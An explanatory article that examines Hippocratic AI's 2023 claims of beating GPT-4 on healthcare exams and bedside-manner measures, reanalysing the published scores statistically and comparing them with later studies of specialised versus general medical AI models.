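# Hippocratic AI's 2023 claims about healthcare exams and bedside manner

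## What Hippocratic AI announced in May 2023

Hippocratic AI is a California company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) systems to talk with patients, mostly by telephone. In its launch press release, distributed through GlobeNewswire on 16 May 2023, the company announced $50 million in funding and a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language (Hippocratic AI, 2023). The company said its model outperformed GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, on 105 of 114 healthcare tests and certifications. It said the model also scored higher on five measures of bedside manner, meaning how a caregiver treats a patient in conversation. The company called it the industry's first "safety-focused" LLM designed for healthcare.

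### The founders and the money

Munjal Shah, the chief executive, had already started several companies, including Like.com, a visual shopping search engine that Google bought in 2010. He told the trade outlet MedCity News that the idea for Hippocratic AI came up in December 2022, on a walk with Hemant Taneja, the head of the venture capital firm General Catalyst. According to the outlet's article *Meet the Startup Promising to Deliver the 1st Healthcare-focused Generative AI Model*, they were discussing ChatGPT, then brand new, and the shortage of healthcare workers.

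Six others founded the company with Shah. *Hippocratic AI* (Parikh and Arastu, 2026), a profile for the research arm of the venture firm Contrary, lists them as Vishal Parikh (product), Meenesh Bhimani (chief medical officer), Subho Mukherjee (science), Saad Godil (technology), Alex Miller (AI operations) and Kim Parikh (data and content). The company's history page, *We Believe Generative AI Can Bring a World of Clinical Abundance*, dates the founding to April 2023, but MedCity News reported at the launch that the team had been at work for several months. The announcement came about five months after the walk.

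General Catalyst and Andreessen Horowitz led the $50 million seed round, a start-up's first large investment from outsiders. According to Axios' *Hippocratic AI launches with $50M seed* (2023), it was one of Andreessen Horowitz's largest seed investments in a healthcare company. General Catalyst's *Our Creation of Hippocratic AI* (2023) describes the firm as one of the company's creators as well as an investor. The investors' praise in the launch release therefore came from part-owners of the company.

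Shah's record in healthcare was also worse than the launch release suggested. His previous company, Health IQ, sold Medicare insurance plans to older people and was backed by a16z. By October 2023 it was in Chapter 7 bankruptcy (liquidation) and faced lawsuits from suppliers and employees. According to MedCity News' *Hippocratic AI CEO* (2023), Katie Jennings of Forbes reported the allegations soon after the Hippocratic AI launch: millions in unpaid invoices, tens of millions in debt, and one lawsuit alleging fraud. Shah said Health IQ had borrowed heavily to grow and could not keep up the payments once interest rates rose. This history does not show that the 2023 scores were wrong, but it gives readers some reason to want them checked by someone else, since Hippocratic AI ran the tests itself.

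### What the company meant to build

The plan was a response to the labour shortage. Training a nurse or a dietitian takes years, and Shah argued that only generative AI could close the gap quickly. In *Investing in Hippocratic AI*, the investor a16z's statement on the deal, Yoo and Larkin (2023) also imagined lower costs, with empathetic phone calls to patients at about $0.10 an hour, compared with $50 or more at the time.

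The company ruled out diagnosis from the start. Its products were to be "patient-facing", meaning they would speak with patients directly, and would do work that Shah considered low-risk. In its launch release, the company listed patient navigators (who help people find their way through a health system), dietitians, genetic counsellors, enrolment specialists and medication reminders. Shah also mentioned lactation consultants and a call-centre agent that could explain a medical bill and remember the caller's file.

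Press coverage made these limits less clear. SiliconANGLE's *Hippocratic AI launches with $50M to build a chatbot for healthcare* (2023) reported that the model would not at first deal directly with patients, which contradicts the launch release. MedCity News, summarising Shah's plans, listed endocrinologists among the roles the models might fill. Endocrinologists are physicians who diagnose and prescribe, so that example is hard to reconcile with a promise to stay out of diagnosis.

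By October 2023 Shah was describing a narrower product. He told MedCity News that the company would not even let customers try the model for diagnosis, because he did not think it was safe. The company would build separate helpers for colonoscopy preparation, knee replacements and the long-term care of people with heart failure, rather than sell general access to the model or one general-purpose AI nurse. "We can't test a broad thing", he explained. At that time he spoke of building "an actual nurse", but in a 2026 podcast episode, NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Hippocratic AI’s Munjal Shah on Building Safe AI*, he refuses to call an AI agent a nurse.

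### Exams, benchmarks and the model to beat

An LLM learns by predicting the next piece of a text, comparing its prediction with the actual text, and adjusting its internal numbers to do better next time. According to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, such a tool is only as good as its training and testing. Even an LLM that predicts text well sometimes states falsehoods fluently, an error that researchers call hallucination.

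Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the example of MedCalc-Bench, which tests clinical calculations. Each item has a patient note, a prompt, and a reference answer. The scoring method measures how closely the model's output matches the reference answer. The simplest method checks whether the two are identical.

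A certification exam is a test that a person must pass to be licensed or certified in a healthcare role. American physicians take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), registered nurses take the NCLEX-RN, and pharmacists take the NAPLEX. Human candidates also need a degree and, usually, supervised practice with patients. The exam becomes a benchmark when an LLM answers the same questions and is scored on how many it gets right, with no degree or supervised practice required.

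GPT-4 was the obvious rival for such a comparison in spring 2023. OpenAI had released it in March, and researchers had already shown that LLMs could pass the USMLE. Healthcare was adopting the technology quickly. Clinicians were using ChatGPT and GPT-4 to help write notes, medical schools were using them to simulate patients for students, and Epic, a large electronic health records company, had announced in April that it would build GPT-4 into its software. Google had a specialised competitor, Med-PaLM 2, but planned to offer it only to selected cloud customers for limited testing, as Hagen reported in *Hippocratic AI launches with $50M to build large language model for healthcare*. Hippocratic AI also tested two other commercial models, which it did not name. GPT-4 outscored both on all ten sample exams printed in the launch release.

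### The three-part case for a safer model

The company wrote that it had focused on certification, training with feedback from healthcare professionals, and bedside manner "to build a safer large language model."

Hippocratic AI began its case for certification by objecting that the USMLE is an exam for physicians, while the company wanted to fill many other jobs in clinics and at insurers. It therefore assembled a much wider set of tests, including material for pharmacists, nurses, and medical coders, who translate treatments into billing codes. It aimed to outscore existing models rather than reach the pass mark.

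Feedback from professionals meant reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which many people credited for ChatGPT's leap over earlier models. People rate the model's answers, and the developers use the ratings to adjust the model towards the kinds of answer raters tend to like. The method passes on the raters' judgement, including their blind spots. If a rater misses a wrong dose in a well-phrased reply, training will still favour that reply. Hippocratic AI's idea was to recruit raters who knew the work, with dietitians rating the model as a dietitian and nurses rating it as a nurse. The launch release gave no figures for this part of the company's case, including the number of raters or any measure of what their ratings had changed.

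Shah said Hippocratic AI would not launch its model in any role unless "the professionals who do that exact task today" agreed that it was ready and safe. This was the most concrete safety commitment of the launch, though it left open how many professionals had to agree. Later in 2023, Shah gave two different answers in one podcast interview, quoted at length in *Munjal Shah*, a December 2023 article in HealthManagement.org's Point-of-View Programme. In one passage he described an LLM that its makers released only when a majority of a thousand nurses had judged it safe in a blind test. In another he required unanimity, saying Hippocratic AI would release its model when "all the nurses at that health system say this is safe".

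The company seems to have held its product back for testing. In October 2023, Shah refused to give a launch date, saying the timeline depended on when the professionals thought the system was ready. Five months later, General Catalyst's *Our Investment in Hippocratic AI* (2024) reported that a first product was entering a third phase of safety assessment, now with partner healthcare organisations, and that the commercial launch would wait until testing was complete.

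Bedside manner was the most unusual part of the company's case. Bhimani, the chief medical officer, argued in the launch release that an accurate answer is not enough, because the way a caregiver delivers it affects patients' emotional well-being and the quality of outcomes. He said the same of billing agents and schedulers. According to Parikh and Arastu, the company trained its model to be optimistic and empathetic because it believed that hope works like a placebo and can improve outcomes by itself. The company believed that no benchmark existed for an LLM's bedside manner, so it wrote one and promised to release it for others to use. A kind system can still give bad advice, but the company linked kindness to safety by counting emotional well-being as part of what a safe system protects.

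### The argument behind the scores

Nobody at Hippocratic AI set out the reasoning from scores to safety as a formal argument. Reconstructed from the launch release, it runs roughly like this:

1. The model scores higher than GPT-4 on the exams that people must pass to work in healthcare.
2. It treats patients more kindly than GPT-4 does.
3. These scores track fitness for the role.
4. So the model is safer for patients.

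The first two premises report measurements, which readers can check by examining the company's methods. The argument depends mostly on the third, that exam marks and bedside scores reflect how well a system does the job. If they don't, the model could score highest in every comparison and still be no safer on the telephone.

The company only partly accepted this third premise. It treated passing exams as necessary but not sufficient, and wrote in the launch release that "Passing the USMLE is not enough" to show that a model is ready for the variety of roles in healthcare. But it faulted the USMLE only for its coverage, and offered more exams as the remedy. Yoo and Larkin doubted exams more generally, saying that passing a medical board exam does not ensure that a model is ready for a real-world setting. Shah's promise to wait for the professionals suggests a similar doubt, since there would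 be little need to ask working nurses if the exam results had settled the question.

Shah told MedCity News at the launch that the early results already showed the value of a model built for healthcare. When the outlet interviewed him again in October, its reporter attributed his confidence to the model's wins over GPT-4. The company seems to have offered the scores as evidence of the model's fitness, but not as proof. It remains unclear how good that evidence is, and Science News reports that some experts doubt whether medical AI tools work as well as their makers claim.

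The word "safer" in the conclusion needs a comparison, and the scores provide only one, with GPT-4. On its history page, under the motto "Do No Harm", Hippocratic AI requires its products to be as safe as an average human doing the same task. A model could be safer than GPT-4 and still less safe than an average nurse. The exam and bedside tables in the launch release had columns for rival models but none for people.

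### How long the headline lasted

In November 2025, Hippocratic AI (2025) announced a valuation of $3.5 billion and more than 115 million patient interactions. It still barred its agents from diagnosing or prescribing. By then its product was Polaris, a system in which a main model talks to the patient while specialist models check it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's agenda for its 2026 Health Summit lists Shah on a panel called "Trailblazing and Trust". The summit was scheduled for 30 April 2026 in Washington, almost three years after the launch. The Chamber's speaker biography of Shah still includes the claim that the company's model outperformed GPT-4 on 105 of 114 healthcare exams and certifications, but gives no date for the comparison.

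Someone probably copied this from an old biography without updating it. The same text is on the company's website, in Hippocratic AI's *Munjal Shah*, where the figure appears twice. Both versions put the company's total funding at $120 million, although it had announced a total of $404 million the previous November.

By 2026, beating GPT-4 was weak evidence of how a model compared with its current rivals. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* summarises a study in Nature Medicine in which Google's general-purpose Gemini answered 97.4% of US medical licensing questions correctly, ahead of two specialised clinical tools. The web address Hippocratic AI gave in 2023 for its full exam results now leads to its *Benchmarking Polaris 5.0*, which compares Polaris with later models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks such as telling apart drug names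 that sound alike. The company was also still promoting bedside skills. On 2 November 2026, Hippocratic AI (2026) announced Polaris 6 Ultra, which it billed as the first healthcare model with "Bedside Intuition".

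## The exam scores and the comparison with GPT-4

The 114 tests included benchmarks as well as certification exams. According to MedCity News, Hippocratic AI ran its model through 106 role-based examinations, three published benchmarks and five bedside manner benchmarks of its own. The model beat GPT-4 on 105 tests, tied on six and lost on three. Its wins included all five bedside manner benchmarks, so on the other 109 tests it had 100 wins, six ties and three losses.

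The role-based exams included dentistry and audiology, and an LLM cannot take all of them in their official form. The NCLEX-RN for nurses, for example, has no fixed set of questions. According to *Performance of ChatGPT on Nursing Licensure Examinations* (Wu, Gan and colleagues, 2024), a computer generates between 75 and 265 questions, depending on how the candidate is doing. That study used practice questions from a website instead, and Hippocratic AI presumably did something similar. In the launch release, the company didn't disclose where its questions came from, how many there were or how it put them to the models. It also wrote that its LLM had "passed 100+ healthcare certifications", but gave no pass marks.

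Hippocratic AI published ten results as a sample:

| Test | GPT-4 | Hippocratic AI's model | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist (NAPLEX) | 70.9% | 91.1% | 20.2 |
| Registered nurse (NCLEX-RN) | 76.2% | 88.6% | 12.4 |
| Acute care paediatric nurse practitioner | 86.7% | 96.0% | 9.3 |
| Professional coder | 65.3% | 71.0% | 5.7 |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology board | 80.3% | 92.3% | 12.0 |
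| Urology board | 67.3% | 77.1% | 9.8 |
| Hospital safety training quiz | 48.5% | 72.7% | 24.2 |
| Registered dietitian | 71.4% | 83.7% | 12.3 |
| Lactation consultant | 79.3% | 98.9% | 19.6 |
| Professional compliance officer | 67.3% | 86.0% | 18.7 |

The sample makes Hippocratic AI's model look better than the full results do. Seven of the ten leads in the sample are above 10 points, but only 43 of the 114 tests had a lead that large. Of the other wins, 31 were by 5 to 10 points and 31 were by less than 5. The sample includes no wins by less than 5 points, and no ties or losses.

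One of the narrowest leads was on the best-known exam, the medical licensing exam. In an article that the Alliance of CEOs reposted on its website, Shah said the model beat GPT-4 by 0.43% on the exam's text-based questions. A count of wins gives that lead the same weight as a lead of 20 points. Shah also cautioned that the models may not have answered the same questions, because each company ran its own subset of the exam. Google had reported 85.4% for Med-PaLM 2, and Microsoft and OpenAI had reported 86.65% for GPT-4. Hippocratic AI had tried to approximate the subset used for GPT-4.

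### Which gaps could be luck

The launch release gives no question counts, but we can work out the minimum length of some of the tests from the percentages, because each score is a whole number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. On the hospital safety quiz, the four models scored 72.7%, 48.5%, 39.4% and 27.3%. The shortest test that allows all four scores has 33 questions, with 24, 16, 13 and 9 correct answers. The same arithmetic gives minimums of 49 questions for the dietitian exam, 87 for the lactation exam and 150 for the paediatric nurse practitioner exam. A test twice as long could produce the same percentages, and the gaps between the models' scores would then be harder to attribute to chance.

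A proper comparison would pair the two models' answers to each question and count only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models are equally good, each of those questions is a coin toss. Hippocratic AI did not publish results by question, so nobody outside the company can run this test, but the totals limit the possible results. On the dietitian exam, the launch model missed 8 questions and GPT-4 missed 14. If GPT-4 missed all of the same 8, the models differed on six questions, and the launch model got all six right. If they never missed the same question, they differed on 22, and the launch model got 14 of those right, which is much weaker evidence that it is better.

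The last column below gives the probability that two equally good models would end up at least this far apart, in either direction, for those two extreme cases:

| Test | Fewest questions that fit | Launch model right | GPT-4 right | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety quiz | 33 | 24 | 16 | 0.8% to 17% |
| Dietitian | 49 | 41 | 35 | 3% to 29% |
| Lactation consultant | 87 | 86 | 69 | under 0.01% |
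| Paediatric nurse practitioner | 150 | 144 | 130 | 0.01% to 0.9% |

The largest lead in the sample, 24.2 points on the safety quiz, may be luck, and so may the 12.3-point lead on the dietitian exam. The 9.3-point lead on the paediatric exam is much less likely to be luck, because that test is longer. The lactation result is hard to attribute to luck, whichever questions each model got wrong. Some of the 31 wins by less than 5 points may have come from a single answer, since one question on a 33-question test is worth 3 points.

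The overall record, however, shows that GPT-4, as Hippocratic AI ran it, really did do worse on these questions. If the two models had been equally good, the odds of Hippocratic AI's model winning at least 105 of the 108 decided tests would be less than one in a trillion trillion. Exams for related jobs cover some of the same material, so the tests are not fully independent, as this calculation assumes, but that hardly matters with odds this small. Even if GPT-4 had won all 31 of the close tests, a record of 74 to 34 would happen by luck only about once in 10,000 tries.

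### Why GPT-4 did worse

Hippocratic AI explained its lead by saying that a model built for healthcare knows more about healthcare. The breadth of the lead, from urology to billing codes, supports this. The 0.43-point lead on the licensing exam fits less well, since one would expect a larger one if specialised training had improved the model's medical knowledge in general. GPT-4 was already strong on that exam, which left less room to beat it, but it also scored 80.3% on the obstetrics board and finished 12 points behind there.

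Another possibility is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. A contaminated model can recall answers it couldn't work out, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new questions. Shah declined to name any of the healthcare datasets used in training, according to the article reposted by the Alliance of CEOs. A Hippocratic AI job advertisement is more suggestive, describing the model as "trained to pass" 114 certifications, the same number as in the comparison with GPT-4.

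This doesn't prove that the model had seen the questions. Nursing students also train for exams, and working through a thousand practice questions isn't cheating. But practice questions resemble each other closely, so if the company trained on one set of exam-preparation material and tested on another, the score would partly measure how similar the two sets were. The lactation result, with perhaps one wrong answer in 87, could come from a model that had studied very similar questions or from one that knew the subject very well, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

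GPT-4 may have had the same advantage on some tests, since OpenAI trained it on public internet data and many practice questions are online.

One way to check for contamination is to compare a model's scores on public and private questions. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from doctors' real requests for specialist advice and published only some of the cases. They deliberately made two models memorise the public cases. Both then scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones, which made the memorisation easy to spot. None of the other models they tested had that pattern. Hippocratic AI could have commissioned new questions after it finished training and reported those scores separately, but the launch release contains no such check.

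The company also picked the tests. It could have left out exams on which its model did badly, but this is unlikely to account for much of the result. To turn an even record into 100 wins and three losses, it would have had to leave out about 97 losses. The comparison would also favor Hippocratic AI's model if the company had used these same tests to decide which version to keep, because that version would have been selected partly for its luck on those questions, and GPT-4 was not selected this way. Hippocratic AI did not describe how it chose the version it reported.

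That leaves the way the company ran GPT-4. The best clue is another model's score in the same table. "Commercial LLM #2" got 0.0% on the pharmacist exam. Blind guessing on four-option questions gives about 25%, which is close to what this model scored on the nursing, paediatric, obstetrics and urology exams. A zero probably means that the model refused to answer or answered in a form the scoring method did not recognise. The same problem could have lowered GPT-4's scores too, though the published figures don't show that it did.

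The wording and layout of a prompt also affect scores. Azimi, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy and Consistency of LLMs in the Registered Dietitian Exam*, tested three models on 1,050 questions, using four kinds of prompt. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, scored 91.9% when asked directly, 94.3% when asked to reason step by step, and 94.5% when it also answered several times and took the most common answer. Step-by-step prompting lowered the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro by about 2 points. Differences of this size could reverse some of the 31 narrow wins, but not a lead of 20 points. More elaborate prompting can have larger effects. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes Medprompt, which gives a general-purpose model worked examples similar to the question, has it reason step by step, and repeats the question with the answer options shuffled. With prompting alone, the model matched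 or beat specially trained medical models on standard benchmarks.

### GPT-4 in other people's tests

Several research groups gave GPT-4 questions for the same professions, and on two of the exams they got much better results than Hippocratic AI did.

The launch release gives GPT-4's score on the pharmacist exam as 70.9%. *Clinical Knowledge and Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models in Pharmacy* (2023), by Angel and colleagues, reports that GPT-4 scored 78.8% on a sample of 137 NAPLEX questions. *Large Language Models and the North American Pharmacist Licensure Examination* (2024), by Ehlert, Ehlert and colleagues, reports 87% and 83.5% on practice sets from two publishers. According to *DrugRAG* (2025), by Kazemzadeh, Mokhtari Dizaji and colleagues, a follow-up by Angel's group found 87.1% on 225 questions. The launch model's 91.1% is about 20 points above the release's figure for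 GPT-4, but would be 4 points above the follow-up's.

On the nursing exam, Hippocratic AI reported 76.2% for GPT-4 and 88.6% for its own model, a lead of 12.4 points. Wu, Gan and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 133 of 150 practice questions correctly, or 88.7%, which is 12.5 points higher than the GPT-4 score Hippocratic AI reported. They opened a new chat for every question so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

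Each group used different questions, so these results don't show that Hippocratic AI's figures were wrong. Its questions may have been harder. The mix of question types also affects scores. In the study by Ehlert and colleagues, GPT-4 got 87.2% on ordinary pharmacy questions but 73.1% on those that require selecting every correct option, and Angel and colleagues found only 53.6% on that type. Some of the researchers may have used later versions of GPT-4, and the nursing questions were freely available online, so they could have been in its training data. Still, the scores Hippocratic AI printed for GPT-4 are close to what others measured for its weaker predecessor, GPT-3.5, which got 75.3% on the nursing questions and 60% to 68% on the pharmacy sets.

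There is no such discrepancy for dietitians. Hippocratic AI reported a score of 71.4% for GPT-4 on the American exam, and *An AI Dietitian for Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus Management* reports 74.5% on 200 questions from the Chinese exam. The two exams differ, but these scores give no sign that Hippocratic AI put GPT-4 at a disadvantage.

The launch model had probably gained something from training aimed at these exams, and GPT-4 was probably capable of more than its pharmacist and nursing scores suggest. Without the questions and the prompts, it is impossible to work out how much each contributed to the gap. The headline figure of 105 wins is good evidence that the model did better than GPT-4 on the company's tests, but weaker evidence that it knew more about healthcare by anything close to 10 or 20 points.

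### Do specialised medical models beat general ones?

Shah's larger claim in 2023 was that healthcare needs a purpose-built model. In June 2026 a team from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin published a direct test of this claim in Nature Medicine, comparing three general models with two specialised tools for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Such tools usually look up medical texts and base their answers on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

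The study had three parts, according to Dennstädt's *Medicine*, an article for the technology site heise. The models first answered 500 questions from MedQA, a benchmark in the style of the US licensing exam. They then did 500 tasks from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. Finally, they answered 100 real questions that NYU doctors had typed into the hospital's own version of GPT. Twelve physicians, who did not know which system had written which answer, graded these answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The team added Google's AI-generated search summaries to this part because doctors see them all the time.

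| System | MedQA | HealthBench (of 100) | Real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

The general models did better than the clinical tools on all three parts. UpToDate's tool also refused to answer 19% of the real questions, against 1% to 3% for the general models. The physicians' safety grades did not differ significantly between the systems. The researchers suggested that larger training sets and faster development may matter more than medical specialisation. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* quotes their conclusion that the clinical tools are "not superior to frontier models on knowledge, communication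 or clinical alignment".

Both companies objected, and OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. Its main complaint was that the general models may have trained on the questions and answers in MedQA and HealthBench, which are public. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the journal's reviewers had raised the same problem and that the authors added the 100 real questions in response. OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the authors had asked for access to its system to power a competing product and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as the rules required.

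UpToDate called the sample small and impossible to reproduce because the authors had not released all 100 questions. Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer of UpToDate's parent company, added that LLMs score the responses in HealthBench and "tend to reward family resemblance" (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*).

These objections are serious for the first two parts of the study but weaker for the third, where the questions had never been public and people graded the answers. The general models led there too, by 0.3 to 0.45 points. But those questions came from doctors who had chosen to ask GPT, which matters for the comparison.

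Within weeks another study had the opposite result. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence came first on all five measures. On accuracy, its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's losses exceeded its wins by 21.1 points. The researchers had no affiliation with OpenEvidence, but the company had approached them three days after the NYU paper came out, supplied the questions and ran the survey. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. OpenEvidence still led on accuracy on questions from HealthBench, which it had not supplied, but by a smaller 14.1 points. The study also gave Bonis some support, because GPT-5.5 strongly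 favoured its own answers when Feng and colleagues had LLMs do the grading.

The questions in the two studies differed. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's doctors tended to ask GPT short questions, while the questions put to OpenEvidence were far longer. Each type of system did best on questions from its own users.

The specialised tools also did better on the NOHARM benchmark, where Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues counted errors that could seriously harm a patient. Four clinical tools made such errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. However, *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* reports that physicians at several centres, also grading blind, preferred a general model, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, to OpenEvidence and another specialised system.

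None of these studies tested Hippocratic AI, and a tool that looks up evidence for doctors differs from one that phones patients. The closest later parallel to the 2023 exam comparison is a study by Kazemzadeh and colleagues, who gave eleven models 141 practice questions for the pharmacist exam. Medical Chat, a specialised model, scored 85%, compared with 81% for GPT-4o and 92% for GPT-5. With only 141 questions, even the 7-point gap between Medical Chat and GPT-5 was not statistically significant.

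## The bedside manner scores

The launch model's leads over GPT-4 in bedside manner were mostly smaller than those in the exam sample:

| Measure | GPT-4 | Launch model | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows empathy | 68.3% | 75.0% | 6.7 |
| Shows care and compassion | 75.0% | 85.0% | 10.0 |
| Makes the patient feel at ease | 29.2% | 57.5% | 28.3 |
| Takes a personal interest in the patient's life | 63.3% | 70.0% | 6.7 |
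| Helps the patient take control | 61.7% | 65.0% | 3.3 |

For bedside manner, Hippocratic AI published only the names of the measures and the percentages. These are harder to interpret than scores on licensing exams, which have known subjects and right answers. The company did not say who rated the answers, how many they rated, what scale they used, or whether they knew which model wrote each answer. If the raters worked for the company and recognised their own model's style, they could have favoured it without meaning to. The company also left out the questions and prompts, as it did for the exams. The prompts matter because GPT-4 usually sounds warmer when asked to act as a kind nurse.

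The launch model's training may also have raised its scores. Healthcare professionals had rated its answers during training, so if similar people scored its bedside manner, it had already learned what they prefer. That would still be an improvement if patients prefer the same things.

### A questionnaire about doctors

Hippocratic AI probably based its measures on the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure, although its launch release did not mention CARE. CARE is a 2004 questionnaire in which patients rate a doctor on ten items, from "poor" to "excellent". EMERGE's *Consultation And Relational Empathy (CARE)* lists the items, which include "Making you feel at ease", "Showing care and compassion" and "Helping you to take control". Three of Hippocratic AI's measures use almost the same words as these items. A fourth, taking a personal interest in the patient's life, is close to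 CARE's "Being interested in you as a whole person". Only "Shows empathy" has no matching item, because the whole questionnaire measures empathy.

If the company did borrow from CARE, it left out six items, including listening, letting patients tell their story and agreeing on a plan. Those three are hard to judge from a single written answer. "Explaining things clearly", which was also left out, would have been easier to judge and is the item closest to the content of the advice. CARE also relies on ratings from patients who have just seen the doctor about their own illness, and nothing in the launch release suggests that patients rated the models.

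Hippocratic AI does not seem to have released the public benchmark it promised, at least not with these five measures. At the launch, the company planned to keep developing its bedside manner benchmarks, according to the article reposted by the Alliance of CEOs. On its current benchmark page, it scores empathy with HEART, a different test that its staff and university researchers published almost three years after the launch.

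### What 30 answers could show

The percentages are again a clue to the size of the test. The release's bedside table, which also covers one of the unnamed commercial models, has 15 figures, and each is a multiple of 1/120 rounded to one decimal place. For example, GPT-4's 29.2% for ease is 35/120, and the launch model's 57.5% is 69/120. Only about one in eight percentages with one decimal place fits this pattern, so it is almost certainly not a coincidence that all 15 do.

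Raters may have scored 30 answers from 0 to 4 on each measure, for a maximum of 120. CARE's five-point scale would produce this if the company counted "poor" as zero. Other designs fit equally well, such as 24 answers scored from 0 to 5, or 120 yes-or-no judgments.

Across 30 answers, the launch model's lead on helping the patient take control is 4 points out of 120. That lead would disappear if the raters had marked four of the model's answers one step lower. The leads are 8 points each on empathy and personal interest, 12 on compassion, and 34 on ease, an average of more than one step per answer.

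Whether a lead could be luck depends on how much the ratings vary from answer to answer. If they typically vary by about one step, luck is an unlikely explanation only for leads of roughly 13 percentage points or more. Only the lead on ease is that large. The threshold would be about the same for 120 yes-or-no judgments, and somewhat lower if both models answered the same questions. Leading on all five measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the raters probably scored the same answers on every measure, and a friendly tone would raise all five scores.

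Research on CARE has found similar results. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how much the differences in average scores reflect the doctors rather than which patients filled in the form. *The Chinese-version of the CARE Measure reliably differentiates between doctors*, a Hong Kong study, reports a reliability of 0.18 with one patient per doctor and 0.89 with 30. *How many patients are required to provide a high level of reliability* reports that the Japanese version needed at least 38 patients to reach 0.8. For nurses, *Measuring empathic, person-centred communication in primary care nurses* reports only 0.6 with 60 questionnaires each, because nearly all the nurses had similarly high scores. So 30 ratings can separate carers who differ a lot, but not ones who are close. These studies also used the total of all ten items, which is steadier than the score on a single item.

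The gap on ease therefore probably reflects a real difference between the models' answers, but we don't know what it was. It could be as simple as GPT-4 opening its replies with a reminder that it is an AI and can't give medical advice. Ease was also the launch model's lowest score, at 57.5%. On CARE's scale, that would be a little better than "good", and GPT-4's 29.2% would be a little better than "fair".

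### Nurses playing patients

The company's next test of bedside manner, reported in *Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024), was much more informative. More than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians, all licensed in the US, played patients in phone calls with the AI. They received a patient's background and a scenario, added details from their own experience, and filled in a survey afterwards. The results cover more than 3,475 conversations.

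The study also added the human comparison that was missing in 2023. The researchers randomly picked 60 of the nurses to have calls with human nurses as well, who worked from the same background information and the same list of objectives as the AI. Four of the survey questions made up the score for bedside manner:

| Question | Human nurses, rated by nurses | AI, rated by nurses | AI, rated by physicians |
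|---|---|---|---|
| Listened to you? | 94.5% | 89.8% | 89.6% |
| Cared about you? | 89.8% | 88.2% | 86.8% |
| Comfortable confiding? | 88.8% | 88.9% | 88.5% |
| Got to know you as a person? | 57.6% | 78.4% | 74.7% |
| Average | 82.7% | 86.3% | 84.9% |

The AI's lead comes entirely from the last question. Without it, the human nurses are ahead by 91.0% to 88.9%.

Getting to know a patient is reasonable to ask about, but role play probably distorts the answers to this question more than the others. The nurse had a list of objectives to get through and little reason to ask a colleague about a fictional patient's family, while the developers had trained Polaris to build rapport. A nurse calling her own patients might do better, or she might be too busy to do as well.

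The human scores also come from only 60 raters. If each rater had given one yes-or-no answer, a score near 90% could easily be off by 7 or 8 points, which is more than the AI's lead with all four questions or the nurses' lead with three. The 21-point gap on getting to know the patient is too large to be explained by the small sample. A far larger group rated the AI. The fairest comparison would have used only the 60 nurses who spoke to both the AI and a human, but the results don't show their ratings of the AI separately.

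As a quality check, the researchers excluded anyone whose first conversations lasted fewer than 20 turns, or about four minutes. Some of those people had probably not taken the task seriously, but the rule would also have removed anyone who hung up early because the AI was irritating. The paper doesn't report how many people were excluded. The participants also knew that they were talking to an AI, which could have raised its scores if they expected little, or lowered them if they disliked the idea of software doing their job.

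Other answers in the survey were mixed. The nurses rated calls with the AI 8.19 out of 10 on average and calls with human nurses 8.04, while the physicians gave the AI 7.86. But 92% of the nurses' answers were in favour of taking another call from the human nurse, compared with 89% when the question was about the AI. The AI scored higher, by 87.5% to 77.9%, on whether they would feel more able to manage their condition, which is close to the 2023 measure of taking control, but the people answering were professionals who already knew how to manage these conditions.

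The study supports the claim that experienced nurses found the AI about as pleasant to talk to as a human nurse. That result is more impressive than beating GPT-4 by 7 points on an undescribed test, even if the AI's lead on bedside manner is doubtful.

### HEART and the taste of AI judges

In January 2026, Hippocratic AI staff and researchers from Stanford, the University of California, San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin published a benchmark with a proper description of its methods. *HEART* (Iyer, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 unfinished conversations between a person in distress and a supporter. In 20 of them, an LLM had rewritten the distressed person's lines to be hostile. Several models and three people each wrote the supporter's next reply, in one to three sentences. Judges then saw two replies side by side, without knowing who or what had written them, and picked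 the better one.

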